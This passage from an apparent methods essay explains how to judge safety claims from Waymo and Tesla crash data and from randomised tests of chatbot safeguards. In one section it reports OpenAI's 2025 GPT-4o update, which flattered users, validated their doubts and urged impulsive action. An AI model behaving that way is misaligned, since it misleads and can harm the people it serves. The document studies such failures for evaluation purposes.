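|---|---|---|---|---|---|
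| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

The Austin result means very little because it rests on only two crashes. With one crash, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% lower than the human rate. Even in San Francisco, the uncertainty from chance alone means the true difference could be anywhere from about 4% to 58%.

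Differences in the records may explain part of the gap between Phoenix and San Francisco. Arizona requires drivers to report crashes that cause $300 of damage, while California and Texas set the threshold at $1,000. The Phoenix police figures therefore probably include more minor crashes, which makes Waymo look better. In the San Francisco area, Waymo drove mostly in the city, but the human figures also cover Oakland and other surrounding areas. If city streets have more crashes per mile than suburban ones, this mismatch makes Waymo look worse.

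The overall 68% reduction isn't fully matched by city and year, because it pools all the human miles. Los Angeles accounts for 41% of those miles but only 10% of Waymo's. The standardisation that works for refusal rates also corrects this. Multiplying Waymo's miles in each city and year by the corresponding human crash rate, then adding the results, gives the 206 crashes that average human drivers would have had over Waymo's mileage. Waymo had 64, which is 69% fewer. The correction makes little difference here, but nobody could have known that without doing the calculation.

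With more characteristics, the cells soon become too small to compare one by one. Analysts then use regression, which estimates all the differences together. For crash counts, a typical model is

log(expected crashes) = log(miles) + a + b × automated + c × city + d × road type + …

Here "automated" is 1 for automated cars and 0 for the others, and exp(b) is the automated cars' crash rate divided by that of the others, with city, road type and the other variables in the model held equal. If b is −1.14, the ratio is 0.32. The model assumes that this ratio is the same in every city and on every road, unless the analyst adds terms that let it vary.

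Regression can adjust only for variables that have been recorded. The government's mileage figures for each urban area aren't broken down by hour, so a model can't use them to compare human drivers and driverless cars at night. Both groups must also have driven in the conditions being compared. Waymo had no driverless freeway miles, so any freeway estimate would have to be extrapolated from other roads. Adjusting for more variables can also bias the comparison. It is reasonable to adjust for the speed limit, which is part of the road, but adjusting for the car's actual speed would remove some of the benefit of a system that prevents crashes by driving slowly.

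### What IIHS couldn't match

IIHS excluded freeways but could not match time of day, the exact streets, or the mix of remaining roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers'. Because these are shares of crashes rather than miles, we can't tell from them which group had the easier driving.

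The study also made no adjustment for the age of the vehicles. Waymo's cars are fairly new, while many people drive cars that lack automatic emergency braking. Tesla's own fleet gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. On roads other than highways, older Teslas without such features had about twice as many airbag crashes per mile as newer ones driven by hand, although their owners probably differ too. If people in newer cars had half the crash rate in the IIHS comparison, Waymo's rate would still be 37% lower than theirs. (The E-value, which comes up later, generalises this kind of calculation.)

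Another difference, this one deliberate, is that the human figures include drunk, sleepy and distracted drivers. That makes the comparison right for a city that wants to know what would happen if robotaxis replaced typical driving, but wrong for a sober, careful driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi home. As Teoh and colleagues say, a crash rate below the human average doesn't by itself make a car "safe".

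### Waymo's own studies

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) summarises work by Waymo's researchers, who reached similar results with other methods. Over the first 7.1 million driverless miles, they found 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmark and 80% fewer crashes with any reported injury. A later study of 56.7 million miles split the crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

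IIHS removed minor crashes from Waymo's side. Waymo's researchers have instead sometimes added an estimate of unreported crashes to the human side. This assumes that the unreported crashes are about as serious as the minor ones Waymo has to report. A rough calculation shows how much this assumption matters. NHTSA estimates, as quoted by Tesla, that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Applying those shares to the IIHS data raises the human rate from 4.06 to about 8.6 crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate, counting all 372 of its driverless crashes, is 7.45 per million miles, only 13% lower. The most likely reason for the small gap is that people don't think of a tap on the bumper as a crash, even when a survey asks, whereas Waymo's sensors record it.

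Waymo's researchers also limited some comparisons to crashes with an airbag deployment or a serious injury, which are hard to hide. This largely avoids the problem of unreported crashes but leaves far fewer cases. In another study, they compared insurance claims.

All these methods favour Waymo, which is reassuring, but they aren't fully independent. Every estimate of crashes per mile relies on mileage that Waymo reports, so an error in that mileage would bias them all in the same direction. The insurance study at least has a different numerator, because it counts claims made by other people.

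### Tow trucks, empty seats and a box on a form

Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for these comparisons. Jang instead compared the mix of crashes for automated cars and human drivers, which doesn't require mileage, so the study could cover every company that files federal reports. It included 2,450 incidents from 2021 to 2026, of which 828 fell in years with matching national data on human crashes. A language model sorted the written descriptions into crash types. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path each made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones.

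A low share of single-vehicle crashes doesn't show that a fleet has a low rate of them, because the share also falls when the fleet has many crashes of other kinds. The study is more useful for the pitfalls it found in the federal data.

Researchers often treat a tow as a sign of a serious crash. In 791 of the incidents only the automated car was towed, while the other party's vehicle was towed in 159. That is odd, because the automated car is usually standing still when someone hits it. Jang suggests that fleet operators collect any car that can't resume driving itself, even if only a sensor is damaged.

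The definition of a severe crash can create trends as well as differences. If any tow, airbag deployment or clear injury makes a crash severe, 29% of the incidents from 2021 to 2024 were severe, and 50% of those from 2025 and 2026. If a tow counts only when the other party's vehicle needed it, the share rose from 14% to 16%. Under the first definition, reversing crashes also appear to make up ten times as large a share of severe crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers, but under the second they disappear.

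Empty cars distort injury comparisons, because a human-driven car always has at least one person in it, while 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody aboard. In Jang's data, somebody was injured in 66% of the crashes of human-driven cars and 28% of the driverless ones, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. Among driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44%, which narrows the gap to 21.8 points. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. The remaining gap isn't a reliable estimate either, because a car carrying a passenger may take different roads at different hours from one driving to its next pickup.

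IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile for Waymo, and empty cars must explain part of that too. Whether to remove their contribution depends on what we want to estimate. Empty cars are irrelevant to someone about to get into a robotaxi. For a city counting injuries, a crash is less harmful when one of the cars is empty, but empty miles also add traffic. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, its 1.28 crashes per million miles would amount to 2.56 for every million miles driven with passengers. That is still 37% below the human rate, but a far smaller reduction than the 68% found when all miles are counted.

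The third trap is the field on the reporting form for who was operating the car. For a driverless car, Waymo enters "none", while its former rival Cruise entered "remote", because its staff could assist from a distance. An analyst studying driverless cars might select only the reports marked "none". For 2021 to 2024, that gives 455 Waymo incidents and one from all other companies, so the study would be almost entirely about Waymo. Including "remote" adds another 120 incidents, all from other companies.

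### Using the cars that get hit as a measure of exposure

When nobody knows the mileage, traffic researchers sometimes estimate exposure from the crashes themselves. They call this quasi-induced exposure. In a rear-end collision, one driver runs into another who, usually, just happened to be in front. Drivers who spend more time on the road should get hit more often, so the number of times a group is struck can stand in for how much it drives:

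relative tendency to strike = times the group strikes / times the group is struck

For all human drivers together, the ratio of striking to struck cars is exactly 1, because every two-car rear-end crash has one of each. Jang found a ratio of 0.121 for driverless cars in the more serious rear-end crashes (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23), which means they hit another car about once for every eight times another car hit them. Without Waymo the ratio was 0.143, but so few crashes remained that the interval ran from 0 to 0.45. The ratio was similar in the IIHS data, where Waymo's driverless cars struck another vehicle in 2 two-car rear-end crashes and were struck in 13, a ratio of 0.15.

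The method assumes that how often a car is hit depends only on its exposure. Suppose an automated fleet runs into other cars as often as human drivers do, 10 times in some period, but brakes so abruptly that others hit it 20 times instead of 10. Its ratio would be 0.5, so it would look twice as safe as human drivers even though it was causing more collisions.

Jang looked for this bias by checking how often the struck car was stationary, which was 52% of the time for automated cars and 65% for human-driven ones. Jang takes this as a sign that the bias is absent, but the evidence is weak because a car that brakes sharply is often still moving when it is hit. The IIHS mileage provides a better test. Per mile, other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than human-driven cars, with a confidence interval from 65% less often to 3% more often. Widespread abrupt braking should have pushed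 Waymo's rate well above the human one.

But the same 40% may mean that the main IIHS result overstates Waymo's advantage. If the risk of being rear-ended depends only on exposure, then Waymo's miles were 40% less exposed to this danger than the average human mile, perhaps because the traffic was lighter or slower. Adjusting for this by dividing the overall ratio of 0.32 by 0.60 gives 0.53, which would shrink Waymo's advantage from 68% to 47%. This is a pessimistic reading, since smooth, predictable driving would also prevent some of these collisions.

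Another problem is that the companies write the reports themselves. From their descriptions, the language model identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the automated car did the striking, according to the recorded point of contact. Jang therefore calculated the main ratio from the form's fixed fields, but the companies fill those in too.

### Tesla and the choice to switch it on

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system. It steers, brakes and changes lanes, but a person has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Its crash rate therefore measures how the software and the driver perform together, and isn't evidence of how the software would perform alone.

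Tesla's best-known figures compare FSD with an estimated US average. The safety engineer Philip Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, points out how much of FSD's advantage comes from that choice of baseline. On highways, FSD went 8.9 million miles between major collisions, according to Tesla's November 2025 figures, against 1.5 million for the average American vehicle, a ratio of 5.9. But manually driven Teslas with modern safety features went 5 million miles, so FSD's ratio to them is 1.8. The difference between the two ratios reflects newer cars, different owners and different ways of counting.

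Tesla counts a major collision in its own cars only if an airbag or similar restraint deploys, while its US average includes any crash in which a passenger vehicle had to be towed. In many of those crashes, no airbag deploys. A letter from Senator Markey's office (2026), drawing on a Reuters investigation, says that Tesla could have used a federal category for airbag crashes. Tesla calls the safety benefit "clear and undeniable", though it acknowledges that the sources differ and that many crashes are never reported to the police. This underreporting makes the US average look safer than it is, so it counts against Tesla.

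Tesla published a better comparison to support its application for European approval. Its *Article 39* dashboard compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features, on four kinds of road, using North American data from January to October 2025.

| Road | FSD: major collisions per million miles | Manual: major collisions per million miles | Difference | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles |
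|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% lower | 63% | 46% |
| Arterial (main through roads) | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% lower | 11% | 10% |
| Urban collector (busier local roads) | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% lower | 22% | 33% |
| Local access | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% lower | 4% | 11% |

Over all roads together, FSD's collision rate was 61% lower than the rate for manual driving. But drivers used FSD disproportionately on highways, where crashes are rarer however the car is driven. Applying the manual rate for each type of road to FSD's mileage gives 752 expected collisions. The actual number was 382, which is 49% lower, so this crude adjustment removed about a fifth of the apparent benefit.

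Tesla says it can't adjust across its fleet for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that all of these may affect when people choose to use FSD. It describes the results as associations, "not as causal estimates from a randomized experiment". That description is accurate, and it would be good to see it next to the advertised figures.

Drivers' choice of when to use FSD could greatly distort the comparison. Suppose that on urban roads there are 0.4 major collisions per million miles in easy conditions and 1.6 in hard ones, whether or not FSD is on. If drivers do 90% of their FSD miles in easy conditions but only 60% of their manual miles, the overall rates would be 0.52 with FSD and 0.88 without it. FSD would appear to reduce major collisions by 41%, even though it has no effect in this example.

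Another of Tesla's comparisons shows that matching the cars and their owners doesn't solve this. It covers lane changes in newer Teslas whose owners had all opted in to FSD. On highways, the system had 8 minor collisions in 163 million lane changes, and the drivers had 528 in 106 million, so the system's collision rate was 99% lower. Software alone is unlikely to account for such a large difference. People may well leave routine lane changes to the car and make the awkward ones themselves, such as squeezing across two lanes to reach an exit.

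Tesla also has to decide which crashes to attribute to FSD. It counts those in which the system was on at any point in the five seconds before the crash, whereas the federal order uses 30 seconds. Koopman argues that drivers can need more than five seconds to understand an unexpected danger and respond. If there were, say, 100 more major collisions between 5 and 30 seconds after FSD switched off, including them would reduce the 49% benefit to 36%. But a longer window would also attribute to FSD some crashes that drivers caused after deliberately taking over. Tesla could easily publish the results for both windows.

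Koopman adds that a very severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, so some of the worst crashes are missing from its data. This biases a comparison with national statistics, but it biases the comparison between FSD and manual driving only if the share of lost crashes differs between them. Koopman says Tesla's report supports no useful conclusion about safety. That is fair for the comparison with the US average, but the road-by-road figures are somewhat more informative. They make it unlikely that FSD with an attentive driver is much worse than manual driving, though they can't establish that it is better.

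### Good and bad news about robotaxis

Tesla also runs robotaxis, some with no human supervisor. In July 2026 its head of AI said that these had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Even with no incidents over that distance, the true rate could be as high as about 8 per million miles. Average human drivers in Austin have 3.48 police-reported crashes per million miles, so they would have a 27% chance of driving the same distance without one. Tesla can also decide for itself which incidents count as "notable".

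Evidence that Tesla's safety has worsened needs adjustment too. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog post from November 2026, argued from federal reports that crashes of both FSD and the robotaxis had risen faster than miles driven. If so, Tesla's crash rates rose, but that doesn't show they are now higher than the human rate. According to the post, city driving also rose from 36% to 42% of FSD miles between Tesla's November 2025 and October 2026 reports. At the 2025 crash rates, that shift alone would raise the overall FSD rate by about 7%.

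A claim that robotaxis crash several times as often as people needs even more care. Counting every federally reported crash for robotaxis but only police-reported crashes for people makes Waymo look 83% worse than people, while the better comparison makes it look 68% safer. When a fleet is small, two or three crashes more or fewer can also change the result completely. Tesla could settle much of the argument by publishing its robotaxi mileage by city and month, with and without a supervisor.

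### June 2025: a break in the series

On June 16, 2025, NHTSA changed which crashes companies must report. Under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies must still report the most serious crashes of automated cars, such as those that deploy an airbag or send someone to hospital. Crashes with only property damage now have a reporting threshold of $1,000. A crash below that threshold must still be reported if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), but mostly not if another vehicle hit the automated car.

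The IIHS sample of 736 crashes gives an idea of the effect. The automated car was the striking vehicle in 68 of them. In another 137 it wasn't, but a person might have called the police. If the new rule had kept only those two groups, the total would have dropped by 72%, to 205, and the share in which the automated car did the striking would have risen from 9% to 33%. A reader might conclude that the cars had become much safer and much more aggressive, when only the reporting form had changed. The real effect is probably smaller, because damage to an expensive sensor can easily exceed $1,000.

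Growth in the fleets can hide the break in the data caused by the new reporting rules. NHTSA expects about 5,425 crash reports a year under these rules, far more than it received under the old ones. To get a consistent series, an analyst can count only the crashes that were reportable throughout, such as those with airbag deployments, and divide by mileage. The new threshold makes the reports more like police records, so future comparisons with human drivers should need less manual sorting. IIHS had three people read hundreds of crash descriptions, a method it considers unsustainable as the fleets expand.

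NHTSA has declined to collect mileage. It calls its crash-reporting order an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects and doesn't intend it for ranking companies. The reports are also a poor basis for ranking, because a manufacturer whose cars automatically transmit crash data will learn of more crashes than one that waits for customers to call. For driver-assistance systems in privately owned cars, the company with the most reports may just be the one that learns of the largest share of its crashes.

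### What a comparative claim needs

Lin and colleagues use automated driving to work out what anyone should specify before using operational records to compare systems. They ask for five things:

- the capability in question, and why the recorded outcome measures it;
- the exposure, meaning the opportunities over which harm could occur;
- the conditions of use that the claim covers;
- how events get noticed, classified and released;
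- who controls the data, who chose the comparison and how independent the evaluator is.

The IIHS study can support a claim that meets most of these: on surface streets in four cities, from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had about two-thirds fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than the average driver in the surrounding urban area. The study can't support the broader claim that self-driving cars are safer than people, which would also cover other companies, freeways and snow.

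The fifth item is the hardest to satisfy, because the company that runs a system usually has the best data about it and the most to gain from a good result. Lin and colleagues would still let companies take part in evaluation, but recommend disclosure, outside audits and replication. They also want companies to decide before deployment what they will record, since nobody can reconstruct missing exposure data afterwards. IIHS could check Waymo's safety claims only because the crash reports were compulsory and Waymo chose to publish its mileage.

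Meeting the conditions makes a claim clear enough to test, but doesn't remove confounding. On its dashboard, Tesla defines collisions, counts miles, separates road types and explains its five-second rule, but confounding remains because drivers decide when to turn the system on.

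## What can randomised tests of safeguards show, and where do they fail?

If a coin flip decided on which trips Tesla drivers could use FSD, the system and human drivers would face a similar mix of easy and hard trips. AI companies can easily run this kind of experiment, often called an A/B test, by randomly giving different users different versions of the same software. The test can reliably show how a safeguard changes whatever the company measures. But the worst harms are so rare that companies usually measure something else, and people who want to get around a safeguard don't always stay in their assigned group.

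### What to randomise

A company can randomise users, conversations, regions or blocks of time, and each choice gives a different estimand.

| Unit | What the test compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A user who always has the safeguard with one who never does | Users influence each other |
| Conversations | One conversation with the safeguard and one without, when the user's other conversations are a mixture | Users carry lessons from one conversation into the next |
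| Regions | A region where everyone has the safeguard with one where nobody does | There are few regions, and they differ a lot |
| Blocks of time, such as alternate days | Periods when everyone has the safeguard with periods when nobody does | Effects spill into the next period, and slow harms don't show up |

Choosing what to randomise is difficult for safeguards that act in the middle of a conversation. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a system that switches ChatGPT to a more careful model when a conversation turns sensitive. The system switches message by message, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, reproduced in Willison (2025). Comparing the switched messages with the rest would not show the system's effect, because the system picks the sensitive ones. Randomising each message would be little better, because every reply depends on the earlier ones. OpenAI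 could instead randomise which users have the system, which would show the benefit of keeping it.

The analyst should count each user in the group to which they were randomly assigned, even if they find a way to turn the safeguard off. Moving those users to the other group would bring back the self-selection that randomisation removed.

A company can check its testing setup with an A/A test, which gives both groups the same version. For *Selling in the Wild* (2026), researchers randomised visitors to 100 shopping sites between AI sales agents, no agent and, on some sites, human staff. Of the 100 sites, 98 passed the A/A test. If the researchers used the usual 5% threshold, about five sites would fail by chance, so two failures are no cause for concern.

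### Ten million users to study a rare harm

Suppose a harm affects 1 in 100,000 users and a safeguard halves it. The number of users needed in each group is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is the share of users harmed without the safeguard and p₁ is the share harmed with it. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it would detect a real effect of this size 80% of the time.

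n = 7.85 × 0.000015 / 0.000005² ≈ 4.7 million

The company would expect about 47 harmed users in the group without the safeguard and 24 in the group with it. The two groups together have 9.4 million users, which is about 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users at the end of 2025 but more than most AI companies have.

This calculation assumes that the company learns of every harmful event and records no false ones. The test quickly becomes infeasible as missed events or false records become more common.

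| Assumption | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|
| The safeguard halves the harm, and the company sees all of it | 4.7 million |
| The safeguard reduces the harm by only a fifth | 35 million |
| The company learns of only a tenth of the harm | 47 million |
| The company counts users flagged by a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate | 7.9 billion |

The last figure is close to the world's population. If people checked every flag and removed the false alarms, the number required per group would fall to 5.2 million, but this would take about 105,000 reviews.

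Limiting the test to people at risk would make follow-up practical, but the company would still have to search millions of users to find them. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If all the harm fell on them, 1 in 70 would suffer it, and the test would need only about 3,300 of them in each group. The company would have to search about 4.7 million users to fill each group, but researchers would then have 6,600 people to follow up, few enough to interview, rather than 9.4 million.

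A longer test can also need fewer users. If the risk is 1 in 100,000 per month, a year-long test needs only about 390,000 users in each group, provided that they stay and their risk doesn't change.

### When the users liked it

In randomised tests of safeguards, most companies measure an outcome that is more common than the harm itself. This substitute is useful only if improving it also reduces the harm, and a test can't establish that without measuring both.

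In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that users had seemed to like in a small test. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had looked at those users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of replies, and how they used the model. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI completed the launch anyway on April 25. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began a full rollback the next day.

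OpenAI's account gives no reason to think the random assignment was at fault. The company tested whether users liked the update, and they did. But it had no launch test for sycophancy, and it had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so good ratings were partly a sign that the training had worked. Testing ten times as many users would probably have produced the same misleading result with a smaller margin of error.

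*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a later experiment that randomly assigned 800 people to talk to one of two versions of GPT-4o. The sycophantic version approved of the user's actions, while the researchers told the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People who talked to the sycophantic version came away with weaker intentions to behave well towards others, and more dependent on the AI. Because the experiment compares approval with condemnation, it can't show how either compares with balanced advice.

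A school trial in Turkey is a better model for testing a safeguard. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* compared students who practised maths with plain GPT-4, with a version instructed not to give the answers away, or with no AI. Practice grades were 48% higher with plain GPT-4 and 127% higher with the guarded version than with no AI. On a later exam without AI, students who had used plain GPT-4 scored 17% lower than those who had never had any AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) puts the exam effects among the 839 students at −0.19 standard deviations for plain GPT-4 and −0.01 for the guarded version, so the safeguard prevented nearly all the damage. Anyone who looked only at practice grades would have concluded that both versions helped students learn.

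People's stated intentions are another weak substitute for measuring what they do. Chatbots often respond to signs of suicidal thinking by giving the number of a crisis line. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) found only one study of whether people use these numbers. About a third of users in that study said they would follow through, but nobody checked whether they called.

Measuring behaviour can give less encouraging results. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), a study run with the moderators of seven large Reddit communities, had chatbots talk to people who had posted toxic comments. The conversations seemed to go fairly well, but the study found no significant effect on later behaviour compared with a control group. Field experiments like this on safeguards in live use are still rare. In 2026, OpenAI introduced a safeguard that recognises warning signs building up across conversations, but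 the evidence it published came from internal tests on difficult cases.

### Assigned and chosen use

The best-known randomised study of chatbots and well-being is a 2025 trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, reported in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly gave them text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and separately assigned them personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

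*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but also socialised less. The study had no group that went without a chatbot, so these changes could just reflect the time of year. After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, the researchers found that both voice groups were less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than the text group. Participants given personal topics were lonelier but less dependent than those who could choose any topic. Participants who used the chatbot longer each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

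The study randomly assigned only the mode and the topic, so its finding about heavy use is an ordinary correlation. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might well have both talked to the chatbot more and felt lonelier.

The finding about voice is less reliable because the researchers adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, which the mode itself affected. People averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text, so someone who spent six minutes a day was an unusually keen user in the text group but an ordinary one in the engaging voice group. Adjusting for time therefore meant comparing different kinds of people, which undid some of the randomisation. Comparing everyone in each group as assigned, without adjusting for time, would have avoided this.

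The trial helped expose confounding in everyday use. On ChatGPT, people who use voice have more emotional conversations than people who only type. When the researchers assigned the mode at random, they found no clear sign of this difference, which suggests that people who want emotional contact choose voice. But nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before, and the effect of assigning it to such people could be quite different from its effect on people who seek it out.

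Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomised AI use itself. They paid 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than thirty assistants in their browsers. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a small effect. If time spent with AI makes people lonely, the heaviest users should have benefited most from stopping. Zhao and colleagues found no sign of that, although their estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest link.

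### When users don't stay in their group

Interference can make a safeguard look better or worse than it is. Suppose each group in a test contains 100 persistent abusers, each of whom will cause one harmful event unless a filter stops them. The filter blocks all 100 in its group, and they open new accounts. Random assignment puts 50 of them in the group without the filter, where they succeed. The filter blocks the other 50 again, and they give up. The company records 150 harmful events without the filter and none with it. But if nobody had the filter, there would be only 100 harmful events per group, so the test exaggerates the benefit by 50%.

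A small test can also overstate how well a safeguard will work after a full launch. Few people look for a way around a filter when only 1% of users have it, but once everyone has it, somebody will find a workaround and post it online.

One remedy is to randomise whole clusters, such as schools or countries, so that most of the influence stays within a group. This costs a lot of statistical power, because members of a cluster resemble each other. If each cluster has m members and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the number needed goes up by a factor of

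1 + (m − 1) × ρ

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment at Alibaba in which 647 customer service workers handled 680,676 chats, about 1,052 each. The company randomised workers, some of whom supervised an AI agent. If ρ, the correlation between outcomes of chats handled by the same worker, were only 0.01, the chats would carry as much information as about 59,000 independent ones.

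Randomising whole countries instead of individual users can make a test of a rare harm impractically large. If each country had a million users, and harm rates varied between countries by about half their average, ρ would be only about 0.0000025. The test would still need 3.5 times as many users as one that randomised individuals, or about 17 countries in each group. Workarounds posted online would also spread between countries.

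Staff can also carry a treatment into the control group. In the trial described in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors supervised an AI in some sessions and worked without it in others. They may have picked up ideas from the AI and used them in the sessions without it, which would shrink the measured difference. The paper proposes giving each student one kind of support throughout, but that would help only if each tutor also provided only one kind.

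### Looking equally hard in both groups

A safeguard that makes harm easier to report will seem to cause harm, as with the "report a problem" button. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a trial designed to avoid this. Penda Health, a Kenyan chain of clinics, randomly gave half its clinicians software that reads their notes and warns of possible mistakes. For the other half, the software ran silently and logged the warnings it would have given. A panel of 108 physicians then reviewed a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit came from.

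In the first month, the silent version showed that clinicians who saw the warnings left only slightly fewer serious ones unresolved than those who didn't. Penda responded by giving the clinicians with the software coaching, peer champions and individual scores. That was good for patients, but from then on the trial estimated the combined effect of the software and this extra support.

Blind review doesn't remove every source of bias, because the reviewing physicians judged care from the written records. For instance, the software gave its most serious warning when vital signs were missing, so clinicians who used it had a reason to write more down. If they had already been taking those measurements without recording them, the reviewers would have mistaken better record-keeping for better care.

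### Short tests and slow harms

OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Emotional dependence may take months to develop, and one way to study it is to vary the amount of exposure. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports two separate trials. In one, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 others talked to it once and answered questions a month later.

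Longer studies lose more participants, and sometimes lose more from one group than another. Zhao and colleagues found that people who had given up AI for two weeks were still less lonely than the others two weeks after the experiment ended. But 76% of the people who had given up AI answered the follow-up survey, compared with 66% of the control group. If lonely people in the two-week group were especially likely to skip the survey, that could explain some of the lasting benefit.

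*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week trial of 1,400 people in which 15.7% of those in the groups that used AI dropped out, compared with 10% in the group that didn't. The paper reports no significant difference between conditions (p = 0.36), but its test statistic gives that p-value only for a comparison of three groups, presumably the three that used AI. If all four groups were the same size, a gap this large between the AI groups and the other group would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The dropout rates are also hard to compare because people in the AI groups had to complete 12 sessions to finish, while those in the other group had to complete only two surveys.

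Companies can follow people for longer without surveys by keeping a holdout group, a small random share of users who stay on the old version for months after everyone else has switched to the new one. Because the other group is so large, the holdout can be smaller than either group in an ordinary test that splits users evenly. To detect a halving of our 1-in-100,000 harm, a company that holds out 1% of its users needs about 3.2 million people in the holdout and 312 million outside it.

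### Leaving people unprotected

If the safeguard in the 9.4-million-user test works as hoped, about 24 people in the control group will suffer harm that it would have prevented. That is hard to defend when the company already has good reason to think the safeguard works.

A company often has no good reason to believe that an untested safeguard helps. The Reddit chatbots made no measurable difference, and a filter that cuts off a distressed user could make things worse. Giving an untested safeguard to everyone is also an experiment on users, and it lacks the control group needed to tell whether the safeguard works.

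Consent is another difficulty. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* argues that users should know about experiments on emotional well-being and opt in to them. That is reasonable, but volunteers may differ from the people most at risk. In Kenya, the ethics committee required no patient consent beyond Penda's usual form, because the study didn't change the care patients would have received during the phased rollout. Randomising the order of a safeguard's rollout can likewise avoid delaying protection for anyone, if the company couldn't have launched it everywhere at once.

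A company can also test two plausible safeguards against each other, so that every user has one. The difference between them will usually be smaller than the difference between a safeguard and nothing, so the test needs many more users. If one safeguard cuts our rare harm by 50% and the other by 40%, telling them apart takes about 86 million users in each group. If both groups have the same rate of harm, the company still won't know whether both safeguards work or neither does.

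## What can a staggered rollout show?

A staggered rollout can show whether a safeguard reduced harm if, without the safeguard, harm would have followed the same trend in the places that already have it as in the places still waiting for it. Companies often launch features on different dates in different regions or customer groups, so this evidence can exist even when nobody planned an experiment. But nobody can check the assumption about trends directly, and AI launches can violate it in several ways.

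### Subtracting one change from another

Suppose a company launches a new filter in one region while another region waits.

| Severe events per 100,000 conversations | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early region, which gets the filter | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| Late region, still waiting | 50 | 46 | −4 |

The early region's drop of 10 probably overstates the benefit, because harm also fell where there was no filter. Comparing the two regions after the launch, 30 against 46, would be worse still, since the early region had less harm to begin with. Difference-in-differences deals with both problems by subtracting one change from the other:

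(30 − 40) − (46 − 50) = −6

This assumes that without the filter, the early region's rate would also have fallen by 4, to 36. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption. In the notation of potential outcomes, where Y⁰ is the outcome without the filter, it is

E[Y⁰ after − Y⁰ before | early region] = E[Y⁰ after − Y⁰ before | late region]

The regions can differ permanently, for instance because one has more cautious users. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2023) explains that the method tolerates selection bias as long as the bias is the same before and after. The method also assumes that the treatment has no effect before it starts. If a company announces its filter in advance and abusers rush to finish their work, measured abuse before the launch rises and the filter looks more effective than it is.

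The −6 is also an estimate for the early region only. If the company started there because the filter handles the local language best, the filter may have a smaller effect in the late region.

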